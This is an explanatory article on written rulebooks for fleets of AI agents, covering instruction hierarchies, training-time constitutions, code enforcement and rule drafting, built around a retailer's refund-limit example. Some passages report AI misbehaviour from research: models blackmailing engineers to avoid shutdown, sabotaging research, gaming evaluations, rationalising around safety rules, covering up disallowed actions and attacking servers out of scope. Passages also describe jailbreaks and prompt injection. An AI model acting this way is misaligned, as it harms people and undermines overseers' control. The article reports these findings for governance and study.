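# Runtime written rulebooks for fleets of cooperating AI agents

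## What a runtime rulebook is and how an agent comes to read it

A runtime rulebook is a set of written rules that an organisation gives its AI agents to read while they work. The rules are ordinary prose, usually in a text file, and every agent in the fleet receives the same ones. Training adjusts the model itself so that it tends to behave in a certain way, whereas a rulebook changes only what the model reads. A rulebook can therefore include details that no model developer could know in advance, such as one company's refund limit.

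Suppose a retailer runs 60 agents on models from two vendors. Forty settle refunds, 15 change code and 5 review what the others do. They all read the same rulebook, and Rule 4 is "Refunds over $200 need a reviewer's approval." A refund agent grants a customer a $150 refund plus an $80 voucher without asking for approval. Whether the agent broke Rule 4 depends on whether a voucher counts as a refund, since the refund alone is under the limit but the two together come to $230. Later the retailer lowers the limit to $100, and all 60 agents have to start using the new limit.

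### Agents and fleets

An agent, in the current sense, is a language model inside a program that lets it act. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as the core, around which developers build a profile (the role the agent is to play), a memory, some way of planning and a set of tools. A tool is a program that the model can call, such as one that searches the web or, at the retailer, pays out a refund. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes the loop. The model generates a message addressed to a tool, the program adds the tool's response to the conversation as a new message, and then it calls the model again. This repeats until the model generates a message that ends its turn. A refund agent might go through a dozen rounds to handle one customer complaint.

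A fleet is a set of such agents that share work or resources and either are deployed by one organisation or work under one set of rules. They may all be copies of one model, but they do not share a running memory by default. When one refund agent gets information from a customer, the other 39 will not have it unless someone puts it where they will read it.

The reason is how a model stores knowledge. Bădică and colleagues compare language models with the knowledge-based systems of the 1980s, which kept facts and if-then rules in an explicit store. Those systems had a "tell" operation, which let an engineer add a statement that the system would reason from thereafter. A language model has no such operation. Training stores its knowledge in numerical weights, and a prompt announcing that Costin Bădică is the new CEO of Google leaves those weights unchanged. The model will use the statement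 for the rest of the session, but not in the next user's session. To make it last, a developer would have to fine-tune the model (train it further), which Bădică and colleagues call costly and complex. Without fine-tuning, an agent can use Rule 4 only while the rule's text is in its context.

### How a rule gets in front of the model

Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* defines a model's context window as all the text the model can refer to when generating a response, including the response itself. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most of Anthropic's current models have a window of a million tokens, and some older ones have 200,000. Messages, tool descriptions, tool results and the model's own output all take up room in the window. The input at each step contains the whole conversation so far, so the model processes Rule 4 again on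 every call.

The system prompt is the block of standing instructions that comes before the conversation. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, it loads first. Anthropic's illustration of how a session starts puts it at about 4,200 tokens, compared with 680 for the notes the agent has saved from earlier sessions. An organisation's own rules usually load after that, from an instruction file. Claude Code reads a plain text file named CLAUDE.md, and recent versions can also read AGENTS.md, which other coding agents use. Anthropic says that the text of CLAUDE.md arrives as a user message after the system prompt, and that "there's no guarantee of strict compliance". A company can also install one centrally managed CLAUDE.md on every machine, which is the closest thing in Claude Code to a fleet's rulebook.

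Once a rule is in the context window, the model reads it as tokens among many others. The model's accuracy and recall fall as the window fills, an effect Anthropic calls context rot, so a rule can be present and still have little influence on what the model does.

Rules can also be lost in long sessions. When a conversation nears the limit of the window, the program can apply compaction, which replaces the earlier text with a summary. Anthropic also describes a milder measure, which drops old tool results but keeps a record that the calls took place. In Claude Code, the effect of compaction on a rule depends on where the rule came from. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the program re-reads the main project file from disk after compaction and puts it back into the conversation. Instruction files in subdirectories return only when the agent next reads a file there.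 An instruction typed into the conversation can disappear. If a manager at the retailer explained Rule 4 to an agent in chat, the summary might keep "large refunds need approval" but lose the $200 figure.

### Whose instructions count for more

An agent's context window holds text from people and programs with very different levels of authority. A customer can write that loyal shoppers have a $500 limit, and a web page can contain text phrased as an order. Developers therefore train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by source and determines which one prevails when sources of different priority conflict. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) tests how well models keep to this hierarchy and distinguishes that from instruction following, which concerns whether a model satisfies a given instruction.

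*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the usual order of priority as system, then user, then tool. Two familiar attacks are attempts to reverse that order. In a jailbreak, a user's instruction overrides the system's instruction to be safe, and in a prompt injection, text in a tool's response overrides the user's request.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* draws finer distinctions, with five levels of authority. Root rules come only from the *Model Spec* itself, and nobody can override them. Next come system messages, which also belong to OpenAI, then developer messages from companies that build on the models, then end users' messages, and finally guidelines, which context alone can override. Tool outputs, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues,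 2026) names Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and users as "principals", meaning parties whose instructions the model should give weight to. Trust declines roughly in that order. Operators usually give their instructions in the system prompt. The model should treat instructions in documents, search results or tool results as information and need not obey them.

The same scheme covers agents that direct other agents. An orchestrator, an agent that hands out work, acts as operator or user to its subagents and treats what they send back as information rather than instructions. If one of the retailer's refund agents sends another a note saying that the limit is now $500, the second agent may weigh the note as a report, but the rulebook has not changed.

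For the retailer, this means that Rule 4's rank depends on how it enters the context window, not on its wording. In a developer message, or in the system prompt of a Claude model, the rule outranks a customer's plea. If the agent instead opens the rulebook with a file-reading tool, the rule arrives as tool output, and under the *Model Spec* it has no authority until a higher-ranking message tells the agent to follow the file. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* points out that model developers fix the role labels during training, so the retailer could create a special tier for the five reviewers only by describing it in prose. Models learn to follow the hierarchy through training, and they can fail to do so. OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*.

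### Three things called a constitution

Companies and researchers like to call such texts constitutions, and the word now covers at least three arrangements that work in quite different ways.

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 is a document for training. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that the company uses it at several stages of training. Claude models also use it to generate training data, such as conversations in which the constitution might be relevant, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses. The text need not be in the model's context window when the model works. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, reports that Richard Weiss got an earlier Claude model to reproduce a version of it that was not part of the system prompt. The published text is over 35,000 tokens long, more than ten times the length of that model's published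 system prompt. Such training produces trained-in values, which are dispositions that a model has whatever text it receives.

McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, reserve the term "constitution" for documents of this kind. They count the *Model Spec* as one and exclude the raw system prompts that the developer xAI publishes. They note that no external, independent adjudicator settles conflicts over what these constitutions mean. At Anthropic, Askell and colleagues chose the word to mean what "constitutes" Claude, in the way that a person's constitution is their fundamental nature, rather than for its legal sense.

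Other constitutions are only text in a prompt, with no mechanism to enforce it. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested one in an experiment where language models played rival firms in a repeated Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and total output determines the price. Two firms selling several goods can collude by dividing the goods between them, at the buyers' expense. Without rules, severe collusion occurred in 50% of the runs. Adding a fixed written prohibition to the prompt brought no reliable improvement.

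The same experiment also tested rules enforced by separate programs. The rules were set out in a "governance graph", a published file that lists the permitted states, the moves between them, the sanctions and the ways to return to good standing. One program, the Oracle, turned public market outcomes into cases backed by evidence. Another, the Controller, applied only the consequences listed in the file and recorded them in an append-only log. Severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs, with 90 runs in each condition across six combinations of models. The programs attached consequences to the firms' decisions but never rewrote them, so the experiment compares a prohibition alone with one backed by penalties, in a market where breaking the rule is profitable. A refund agent earns nothing by ignoring Rule 4, so plain text may well work better for it than it did for the simulated firms.

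### What an instruction file lacks

The most exacting definition comes from an engineer at Cardiff University who studies buildings in which agents act for tenants, owners and the electricity grid. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, defines a constitution for such a society as an enumerated, machine-interpretable and enforceable set of higher-order rules with four features:

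1. The rules bind every agent admitted to the society, regardless of who built it.
2. They govern the creation, amendment and repeal of lower-order rules, such as tariffs.
3. They are entrenched, so that amending them takes a more demanding procedure than an ordinary rule change.
4. Machinery distinct from the agents enforces them at run time.

In a research agenda, Ghoroghi gives a hypothetical example set in an office block on a summer afternoon. The grid offers money for lower demand, so the building operator's agent proposes running the chilled water three degrees warmer. A verifier, a program that simulates the building, predicts 27.5°C on the top floor. It adds 1.2 degrees to allow for its own error, a margin Ghoroghi calls illustrative. The result, 28.7°C, is above the entrenched ceiling of 28°C, so the verifier blocks the command before it reaches the chiller. The agent then proposes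 a two-degree increase, which the verifier allows because the predicted peak is 27.9°C with the margin included. Making a forbidden action impossible to carry out, as the verifier does, is called regimentation, as opposed to detecting a breach and penalising it.

An ordinary instruction file falls well short of the four features. It comes closest to meeting the first. A centrally managed CLAUDE.md loads for every user of a machine, and individual developers cannot exclude it, though Anthropic notes that it will not load in a session started with CLAUDE.md loading switched off. Agents from another vendor need a separate way to receive the rules. As for the second feature, such files normally hold first-order rules, such as which tests to run before saving a change. An author could add a rule about changing the rules, but the format does not require one. A typical project file lacks the third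 feature, since every line is as easy to edit as any other, and Claude itself will add a line if a user asks.

The fourth feature is missing by design. Anthropic describes these files as "context, not enforced configuration" and tells developers who need to block an action to use permission settings and hooks, which are commands that run at fixed points whatever the model decides. An organisation can therefore supply the fourth feature only outside the file. Rule 4 cannot block a payment just by being in the rulebook, but the retailer could program its payment system to reject any refund over $200 that lacks a reviewer's approval.

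A constitution used in training is still useful when agents have a runtime rulebook. Ghoroghi treats trained disposition and runtime rules as complements because "no polity has ever relied on good character alone".

### Where the idea comes from

Researchers were writing rules for societies of software agents long before those agents ran on language models. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues trace the work to Shoham and Tennenholtz's 1995 paper on social laws. A social law is a constraint that a designer imposes on all agents in a system to remove undesirable equilibria and coordination failures, while leaving each agent free to make its own decisions within that constraint. For example, a designer might require every warehouse robot to keep to the right. From 2006, Boella and colleagues helped to develop this into the study of normative multi-agent systems, which treats obligations and prohibitions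 as distinct objects that designers specify formally and the system enforces while the agents run. Researchers in the field also studied how a society should revise its norms when they fail.

Electronic institutions, which Esteva described in 2001, turned the theory into an engineering method. The designer writes a machine-readable specification of roles, the "scenes" in which agents meet and the messages each role may send there. Middleware, a layer of software between the agents, admits them and applies sanctions, whatever their internal design. By 2004 a system called AMELI ran such institutions as a live service. A runtime rulebook is also meant to govern agents from outside, but it is written in natural language instead of a formal one. Bădică and colleagues see this as a drawback, because natural language is prone to the ambiguity that formal languages were meant to limit. The retailer's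 Rule 4, written in English, did not specify which payments count towards the $200, so the first agent that had a voucher to give had to decide. A programmer writing the same rule for an electronic institution would have had to settle this before the check could run.

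## Choosing what to write down, what to leave to training and what to put in code

The retailer can bind its agents to a norm by relying on values the models learned in training, writing the norm in the rulebook, or building it into the software through which the agents act. It can also combine these methods. Rule 4, for example, could be a line in the rulebook, a check in the payment system, or both.

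A model's developer decides what the model learns in training. A business can sometimes fine-tune a vendor's model, but the retailer would have to fine-tune both vendors' models and repeat the work for each new version. Cost is one obstacle, and *MAC* (2026), which describes a system of agents that derives written rules from examples, identifies another, the risk that a model memorises sensitive training data. By contrast, anyone with permission to edit the rulebook file can add, change or remove one rule without touching the others.

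The methods also differ in which agents they affect. Training changes one model at a time, whereas rules enforced at runtime can bind a mixed society of agents "whatever their inclinations", as Ghoroghi puts it. Written rules that aren't enforced reach every agent that loads them, but some agents may follow them more closely than others.

Anyone at the retailer can read the rulebook, and a programmer can read the payment system's code, but nobody can read a norm off a model's weights in the same way. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team for studying the inner workings of models used to aim mainly at understanding them fully. The team now gives more weight to research that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. For a company that buys its models, the practical way to learn their values is to test how they behave.

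The $150 refund with the $80 voucher shows how each method deals with a case nobody foresaw. A check that adds up only refunds will let the payment through every time. An agent with Rule 4 in its context may or may not work out that the voucher counts as a refund. An agent with no rule has only its general dispositions, which might include caution with other people's money but not a $200 threshold.

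Rules in code hold up best under pressure, since a customer's arguments cannot make a payment system approve a refund. But code still depends on correct inputs. In Ghoroghi's office block, for example, errors in the verifier's simulation cause the system to enforce rules incorrectly.

| | Trained-in values | Rulebook text | Program code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can set them | The model's developer, or a customer able to fine-tune | Whoever controls the file | Whoever controls the software that carries out the action |
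| Which models they reach | One model at a time | Every model that loads the text | Every agent that has to act through the software |
| How to inspect them | Test behaviour | Read the text, then test how models apply it | Read and test the program |
| Unforeseen cases | General dispositions apply, if they carry over to the new setting | The model interprets the words | The program applies its condition literally |
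| Under pressure | Can withstand contrary instructions, but later training can wear them down | Persuasion, a long session or a contrary trained habit can defeat it | Withstands persuasion, but fails if its inputs are wrong or agents have another route |

### How far trained-in values carry over

Trained-in values take up no room in the context window, and they can apply in situations for which nobody wrote a rule. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution relies on this. It mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. The retailer needs to know whether an agent will act on these values when it handles refunds with a payment tool, a task unlike anything in its training.

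The most detailed evidence comes from a failure in Anthropic's models. In fictional tests, models from several companies had blackmailed engineers to avoid shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute Claude 4's behavior largely to a gap in its safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of chats without tools, and it did not carry over to a model acting through tools. To find out what would carry over, they trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often each version took the unethical option in three tests involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

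Training on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant turning down temptations very similar to those in the tests lowered the misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then generated transcripts with extra instructions in the system prompt, for example to defer to people on important decisions, and removed the instructions before training. In these transcripts the assistant still turned down the temptation, but it more often reasoned about its ethics and values as it did so. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% when the researchers enlarged the data from roughly 29 million tokens to 85 million.

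Training on three million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The conversations looked quite unlike the tests. The resulting model also had the best overall score for misbehaviour on a broader automated assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on the test-like scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

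Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models (models not yet trained as assistants) on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents survived reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for outputs that score well, but that stage rewarded harmlessness. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

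In the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. A retailer that gives its refund agents a persona called "Robin" may therefore get less of the trained character than it expects. The result comes from one test on an old model, but the retailer could easily run its own test cases with the agent named Robin and then Claude.

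Lindsey's assessment, seven months later, is less encouraging. He writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions incidents in which Claude and other AI systems directed cyber exploits at real people and systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions. His assessment is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, where the best data generalised well and the most obvious data did not. But a company that buys a model can't easily tell which kind of data produced a given value.

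Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found the same unevenness within a single rule. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model with downloadable weights, on a constitution of five rules. Two were arbitrary preferences, for six listed cheeses and for America, and the model learned them almost perfectly. Another was never to game an evaluation. On short writing tasks with an exploitable scoring method, the trained models cheated less than the original. On multi-step coding tasks that an agent could pass only by cheating, they cheated about as often as the original. The retailer's 15 coding agents do the second kind of work, so good behaviour in chat would be weak evidence of how they behave on the job.

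### Why a rulebook depends on training

A written rule affects a model only because training has made the model responsive to text, and training also limits what the rule can achieve. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, for example, contains root rules that no developer's message can override. Suppose the retailer wrote a rule telling agents to assure customers that a recalled heater is safe. Some agents would probably refuse, and since the fleet runs on models from two vendors, the refusals might differ. Clearer wording would not fix this.

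Training can also make a model more likely to do what the written rules forbid. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, rewarded a small model for certain behaviours, such as choosing a delayed payoff over an immediate one, and then gave it a system prompt that required the opposite. The model followed the prompt less the longer it had been trained.

Khursheed and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison, because they tested both trained and written rules against the same reward for breaking them. After training the constitution into their models, they used further reinforcement learning to reward answers to harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. The original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 8% of such requests at first and 82% within 60 steps of this training. The models that had learned the constitution had reached 60% by then, and had roughly caught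 up with the original after 120 steps. Khursheed and colleagues then put the constitution into the developer message, where a company would put its rulebook, but this did not bring the rate of harmful answers back close to its earlier level.

By then the models had learned to use their knowledge of the rules to get around them. In 92% of their harmful answers, the reasoning included a claim that the rules did not cover the request, for example because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". The same was true of 34% of the original model's harmful answers after the same training.

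The retailer's vendors may accidentally train models to break rules. For example, a coding exercise with a flawed test rewards a model for exploiting the flaw. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that such training may be one factor in recent incidents where models broke rules they knew. In one of these, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face's servers although they had noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. Adding a sentence to the rulebook would be a weak response to such a failure, because the agents already had the relevant information.

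The two research teams seem to disagree about the value of giving reasons. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model must learn why good behaviour makes sense. Khursheed and colleagues compared a constitution of bare rules with a second that said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and a third that derived the other rules from American interests. They found little difference in how the resulting models behaved on harmful requests, coding tasks or tests of honesty. But this experiment changed the justification in the constitution and mainly tested whether models kept to their training when rewarded for acting against it. Kutasov and colleagues instead changed the reasoning in the example responses and tested the models on unfamiliar dilemmas. America's lead in AI is also only distantly related to a rule against helping someone make a weapon. The results leave open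 whether a short, relevant reason beside a rule in a prompt would help.

Neither team compared the two approaches directly by training a norm into one copy of a model, putting the same norm in the prompt of another copy and giving both the same cases. But both teams used prompted rules to produce training data, so the two approaches overlap. Khursheed and colleagues used context distillation, in which they put the constitution in the developer message, collected answers that complied with it and then trained the model on those answers without the message. In *Teaching Claude Why*, a Claude model rewrote each piece of advice with the relevant section of the constitution in its context. When Kutasov and colleagues left that step out, the trained model's misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. An organisation that can fine-tune its models could therefore start with a written rule and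 train it in once the wording has stopped changing.

### What each added rule costs

Rules are quick to write, so rulebooks tend to grow. The best measurements of how the extra text affects agents come from software development, where people write AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files for a project's code repository. Three studies from 2026 compared agents with and without these files.

In the largest study, *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark (earlier named AGENTbench, and CTXBENCH in the paper's newest version) of 138 real programming tasks from 12 lesser-known repositories whose developers had written instruction files. They added 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, an established benchmark whose repositories had no such files. Four combinations of agent and model attempted each task without a file and with a file the agent had generated. They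 also attempted the 138 new tasks with the developers' own file.

Neither kind of file made a statistically significant difference to the success rate compared with having no file. Generated files lowered it by an average of 0.5% on SWE-bench Lite (p = 0.87) and 2% on the new tasks (p = 0.37), and developers' files raised it by 2.4% (p = 0.21). The only significant difference was that developers' files did better than generated ones (p = 0.038). The version of the *Evaluating AGENTS.md* abstract on the ICLR conference website says that the files "tend to reduce task success rates", which is a stronger claim than the newest figures support.

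Generated files raised the cost of runs by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks, and developers' files raised it by up to 19%. Agents mostly followed the files' instructions. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file did not mention it. With a file present, they also ran more tests, searched more and read more. GPT-5.2 used 20% more reasoning tokens with developers' files. The additional work seldom changed whether agents solved the task.

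In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got a different result on efficiency. They had OpenAI's Codex agent redo 124 small code changes from 10 repositories, once with the AGENTS.md file and once without. With the file, median running time fell from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds (28.6%) and median output fell from 2,925 to 2,440 tokens (16.6%). Both differences were significant. Median input tokens hardly changed. The researchers did not check whether the code was correct, but they looked through 50 outputs to make sure the agent had made a real attempt.

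It is not clear why files saved time in one study and added cost in the other. Lulla and colleagues used only changes of up to 100 lines in repositories whose files described the project's structure and conventions. They suggest that such a description may spare the agent some exploration. Gloaguen and colleagues looked for that effect but found that agents with a file took about as many steps to reach the relevant code as agents without one. GPT-5.1 mini took significantly more, partly because it kept opening a file already in its context.

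*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested this in 288 runs of two agents, Claude Code and Codex, on 17 tasks from three repositories. The agents had either no context file, the whole file always in context, or a set of topic pages they could look things up in. Claude Code passed 53.3%, 55.6% and 55.6% of its runs in these three conditions, and Codex passed 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%. Khatri found no significant effect, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful one. In Khatri's simulation, it would have detected even a 30-point difference only 57% of the time.

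Khatri's look at the near misses is more informative. In those runs the agents had failed through faulty design or wiring, which a page of project facts could not have fixed. One line in one file does seem to have helped, a warning in the instructions for the opshin compiler that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code started the full suite an average of 3.67 times per run without the file and 2.44 times with the file in its context, and the average run took 2,066 seconds instead of 2,689. Khatri treats this result as exploratory because it came from a post hoc analysis, not from the preregistered measures. It also rests on only a few tasks, and Codex's running times showed no such effect. Still, a rulebook should contain facts like this one, which an agent could not easily guess and which change what it should do.

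These studies measure whether agents complete programming tasks, not whether they follow rules or work well together. Rule 4 is meant to limit losses, and it may well slow refunds. A file that leaves the success rate unchanged could still be worth having if it gets 60 agents to do the same thing. The uv figures come closest to measuring compliance, and they are encouraging, but using a named tool is an easy instruction to follow, and no customer is trying to persuade the agent to ignore it. All three studies also used models that newer ones have since replaced.

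They offer little evidence about how adherence changes as rules multiply. Gloaguen and colleagues found that file length had no significant effect on task success, with developers' files ranging from 24 to 2,003 words. But an agent can pass every test while breaking half the style rules. Anthropic warns that recall declines as the context window fills, which is a reason to expect agents to follow long rulebooks less reliably.

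A long rulebook can also produce frequent breaches even if adherence to each rule stays the same. Suppose an agent keeps each rule 99% of the time, every rule applies to every task, and lapses are independent. The agent will keep all of 10 rules in about 90% of tasks (0.99 to the power of 10), but all of 100 rules in only about 37%. These figures are not predictions, because real lapses are not independent and most rules don't apply to most tasks. If adherence to each rule also falls as the rulebook grows, breaches will be even more frequent.

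Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to include only instructions that agents need and cannot find elsewhere in the repository, such as unusual conventions. The same test suits a fleet's rulebook. A rule that agents would follow anyway still uses tokens on every call and can weaken the effect of Rule 4.

### Assigning five norms

The retailer can take each norm through four steps.

1. Ask whether a program could tell, from data it already has, that an action would break the norm, and could do so before the action takes effect. If it could, and a single breach would be costly, put the norm in code.
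2. Otherwise, run agents from each vendor on sample cases without the rule, using their real tools and including some customers who push back. If the agents comply, leave the norm to training and keep the cases for testing the next model.
3. If they do not comply, write the rule and run the same cases again. Keep it only if behaviour improves.
4. If breaches continue at a rate the retailer cannot accept, take the decision away from the agents and give it to a person.

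Code comes first because a good test result cannot rule out rare failures. If an agent gets through 100 independent cases without a breach, its true breach rate could be about 3%, since an agent with that rate would pass all 100 about one time in 20. At 1,000 refunds a day, a 3% rate would mean about 30 breaches a day.

Rule 4 goes into code at the first step because the payment system has the amount of each refund and can record whether a reviewer has approved it. To program the check, the retailer has to settle the question of vouchers. The rule should also stay in the rulebook so that agents know to ask for approval at the start. Otherwise, an agent will promise a customer $250 and the payment system will then reject the refund.

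A ban on agents seeing customers' full card numbers also belongs in code, and in this case a written rule adds almost nothing. The retailer can remove the digits before a record reaches any agent, so an agent cannot leak them, however persuasive the person asking is.

Code cannot reliably enforce honesty towards customers, because no program can reliably recognise a misleading sentence. Both vendors presumably train for honesty, so the retailer should begin with the second step. Suppose the test shows that the agents tell the truth about refunds but, to calm angry customers, promise delivery dates that the carrier has not confirmed. The rule "Give a delivery date only if the carrier has confirmed it" would address that failure. "Be honest" would be a poor addition to the rulebook, since the agents are already honest in most respects.

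The coding agents need to know that the retailer's full test suite takes 25 minutes and that they should run only the tests relevant to a change. No vendor could have trained this in, and breaking the rule wastes time rather than money, so a line in the rulebook is enough. The refund agents don't need that line if the retailer can send different parts of the rulebook to different agents.

Under the hardest of the five norms, an agent that suspects a customer of fraud should pass the case to a reviewer without accusing anyone. Training may well make the agent polite, but it cannot teach the agent that this company wants a reviewer to take over. A program could flag customers with, for example, four refunds in a month, but it would miss a customer whose story keeps changing. The norm therefore has to be written down, and its effect depends on how an agent interprets "suspects". One model may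 hand over every customer who has lost a receipt, while another may wait until it has something close to proof.

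## Drafting rules that different agents will read the same way

The fraud norm depends on the word "suspects", and Rule 4 depends on the word "refund". Two agents can interpret either word differently and so act differently, even though both are trying to follow the rule. The retailer can find many such words before giving the rulebook to the fleet. The author first states who must do what, when, and what happens if they don't, and gives the rule an identifier and a purpose. The author then tests the wording on hard cases with several models and revises it where their answers differ or are wrong. A clear rule can still contradict another one, so the author also has to check it against the rest of the rulebook.

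### The parts of a rule

In 1995 the political scientists Crawford and Ostrom, in *A Grammar of Institutions*, proposed a common syntax for the statements that govern a group of people, whether these are laws or office customs. A revised version in Ostrom (2005) has five parts, known by their initials as ADICO:

- Attributes: whom the statement applies to. If it names nobody, it applies to every member of the group.
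- Deontic: "must", "must not" or "may".
- Aim: the action or outcome in question, which people must be able both to bring about and to avoid.
- Conditions: when and where the statement applies. If it gives none, it applies at all times and in all places that the group's rules cover.
- Or else: the consequence that the group has assigned to a detected breach.

Crawford and Ostrom reserve the word "rule" for a statement with all five parts. A statement without an Or else is a norm, such as a sign telling people to clean the office microwave after use. If it also lacks a deontic, it is a shared strategy, such as the habit that the person who placed a call rings back if it drops.

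For Ostrom, a norm with an "or else" becomes a rule only if the group has decided on the consequence, another rule or norm allows or obliges someone to impose it, and someone has the job of watching for breaches. By this test, the written ban on collusion in the Cournot experiment was only a norm, and it brought no reliable improvement. In the experiment's companion paper, *Institutional AI: A Governance Framework for Distributional AGI Safety*, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) use the same vocabulary to describe the governance graph, which adds the missing "or else."

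In *The Institutional Grammar*, Siddiki, Brady and Frantz (2023) describe a later revision with a sixth part, the object, which receives the action. The revision also separates statements that direct behaviour from those that define things. In their example from water regulation, one sentence requires treatment plant owners to submit an operations plan, with temporary loss of their licence if they don't. Another defines "effluent" as water that flows out of a treatment process.

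The grammar makes the gaps in Rule 4 easy to see.

| Part | Rule 4 as first written | Rule 4 redrafted |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | None, so every agent | A refund agent |
| Deontic | "need" | must |
| Aim | Get | obtain |
| Object | A reviewer's approval | a reviewer's approval |
| Conditions | The refund is over $200 | before it grants a customer more than $200 in compensation for one order |
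| Or else | None | or else the payment system will reject the payment |
| Definition | None | "Compensation" means refunds, vouchers and store credit, added together |

The first version named no agent, so by default it also covered the five reviewers, who would have needed each other's approval for their own large refunds. It also did not say whether two $150 refunds on the same order counted separately. The voucher dispute came from the missing definition, and specifying more carefully who must act and when would not have prevented it. The "Or else" is real because the retailer has programmed the payment system to refuse payments that lack approval.

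Permissions need particular care. Ostrom points out that a rule allowing people to cut trees with a permit implies that they may not cut them without one. A model might not infer from "Refund agents may offer vouchers of up to $50" that larger vouchers are forbidden. If the retailer wants to forbid them, it should say so.

A rule's identifier, such as R4, should stay the same when the wording changes, so that a reviewer's note from March and an agent's question in June clearly refer to the same rule. The retailer should not reuse a repealed rule's number. R4's purpose might read "to have a second agent check any large payout". This gives some guidance to an agent that wants to send a customer a free $300 replacement, which the definition does not mention. But an agent could also use the stated purpose to justify ignoring the rule's wording, for instance when it has already checked the payout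 twice itself. The experiments on giving models reasons did not settle whether a short reason in a prompt helps, so the retailer should test R4 with and without the purpose line.

Crawford and Ostrom devised their grammar to analyse human institutions, and its value for instructing language models is an inference. The reason to use it is that two readers can fill in a missing part of a rule differently. Completing every part does not guarantee that they will read the rule the same way, and only a test can show whether they do.

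### Measuring disagreement between models

The fullest test so far is in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025), which rephrased 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude as requirements, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." The test cases were 5,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between people and ChatGPT. The judges were five models with downloadable weights, two from the Qwen family, two from Gemma and one from Llama. Each judge read a rule, a user's prompt and the response, then answered yes or no on whether the response complied.

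He and colleagues first had the judges apply all 56 rules to 1,000 of the conversations, then studied the five most disputed rules on all 5,000. The judges disagreed on 20 of the 56 rules in more than half of the tested cases. For two of those rules, one about recognising a right to equality and one about desiring only humanity's benefit, at least one judge dissented in more than 85% of cases.

Counting the cases without consensus treats a 4 to 1 split like a 3 to 2 split. He and colleagues therefore also measured Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of answers is. If a share p of the judges answer yes and a share q answer no, the entropy in bits is

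H = −(p log₂ p + q log₂ q).

Suppose the retailer shows five models the first version of Rule 4 and the $150 refund with the $80 voucher, and asks whether the agent needed approval. It gets three yes answers and two no answers. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, the two terms are 0.44 and 0.53, and H is 0.97 bits. A 4 to 1 split gives 0.72 bits. If all five answers are yes under the redrafted rule, H is 0. The maximum for a yes-or-no question is 1 bit, when the answers divide evenly.

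He and colleagues scored each rule by averaging the entropy over all the conversations, which can hide a serious problem. If the retailer tests R4 on 20 cases and the models split 3 to 2 on one of them and agree on the rest, the average is only about 0.05, even if that one case comes up every day. He and colleagues formally state their goal as reducing disagreement in the worst case, although their experiments minimised the average. The retailer should check both the average and the worst case.

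Some of the disagreement probably concerned whether a rule applied at all. If a user asks for a spreadsheet formula and the response supplies it, one judge could say the response "clearly" recognised a right to equality because it did nothing against equality, and another could say it didn't because it never mentioned the subject. In Crawford and Ostrom's terms, the rule has no conditions and so applies to every response. Many of a retailer's rules will be less abstract, and its agents may disagree about them less often.

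### Telling every model how to read

Courts have the same difficulty with statutes, and He and colleagues borrowed twelve interpretive strategies from legal practice. The "narrow" strategy corresponds to textualism, which keeps to the words of a law, and the "broad" one to purposivism, which reads the words in light of the law's purpose. The other ten come from more specific maxims that judges use.

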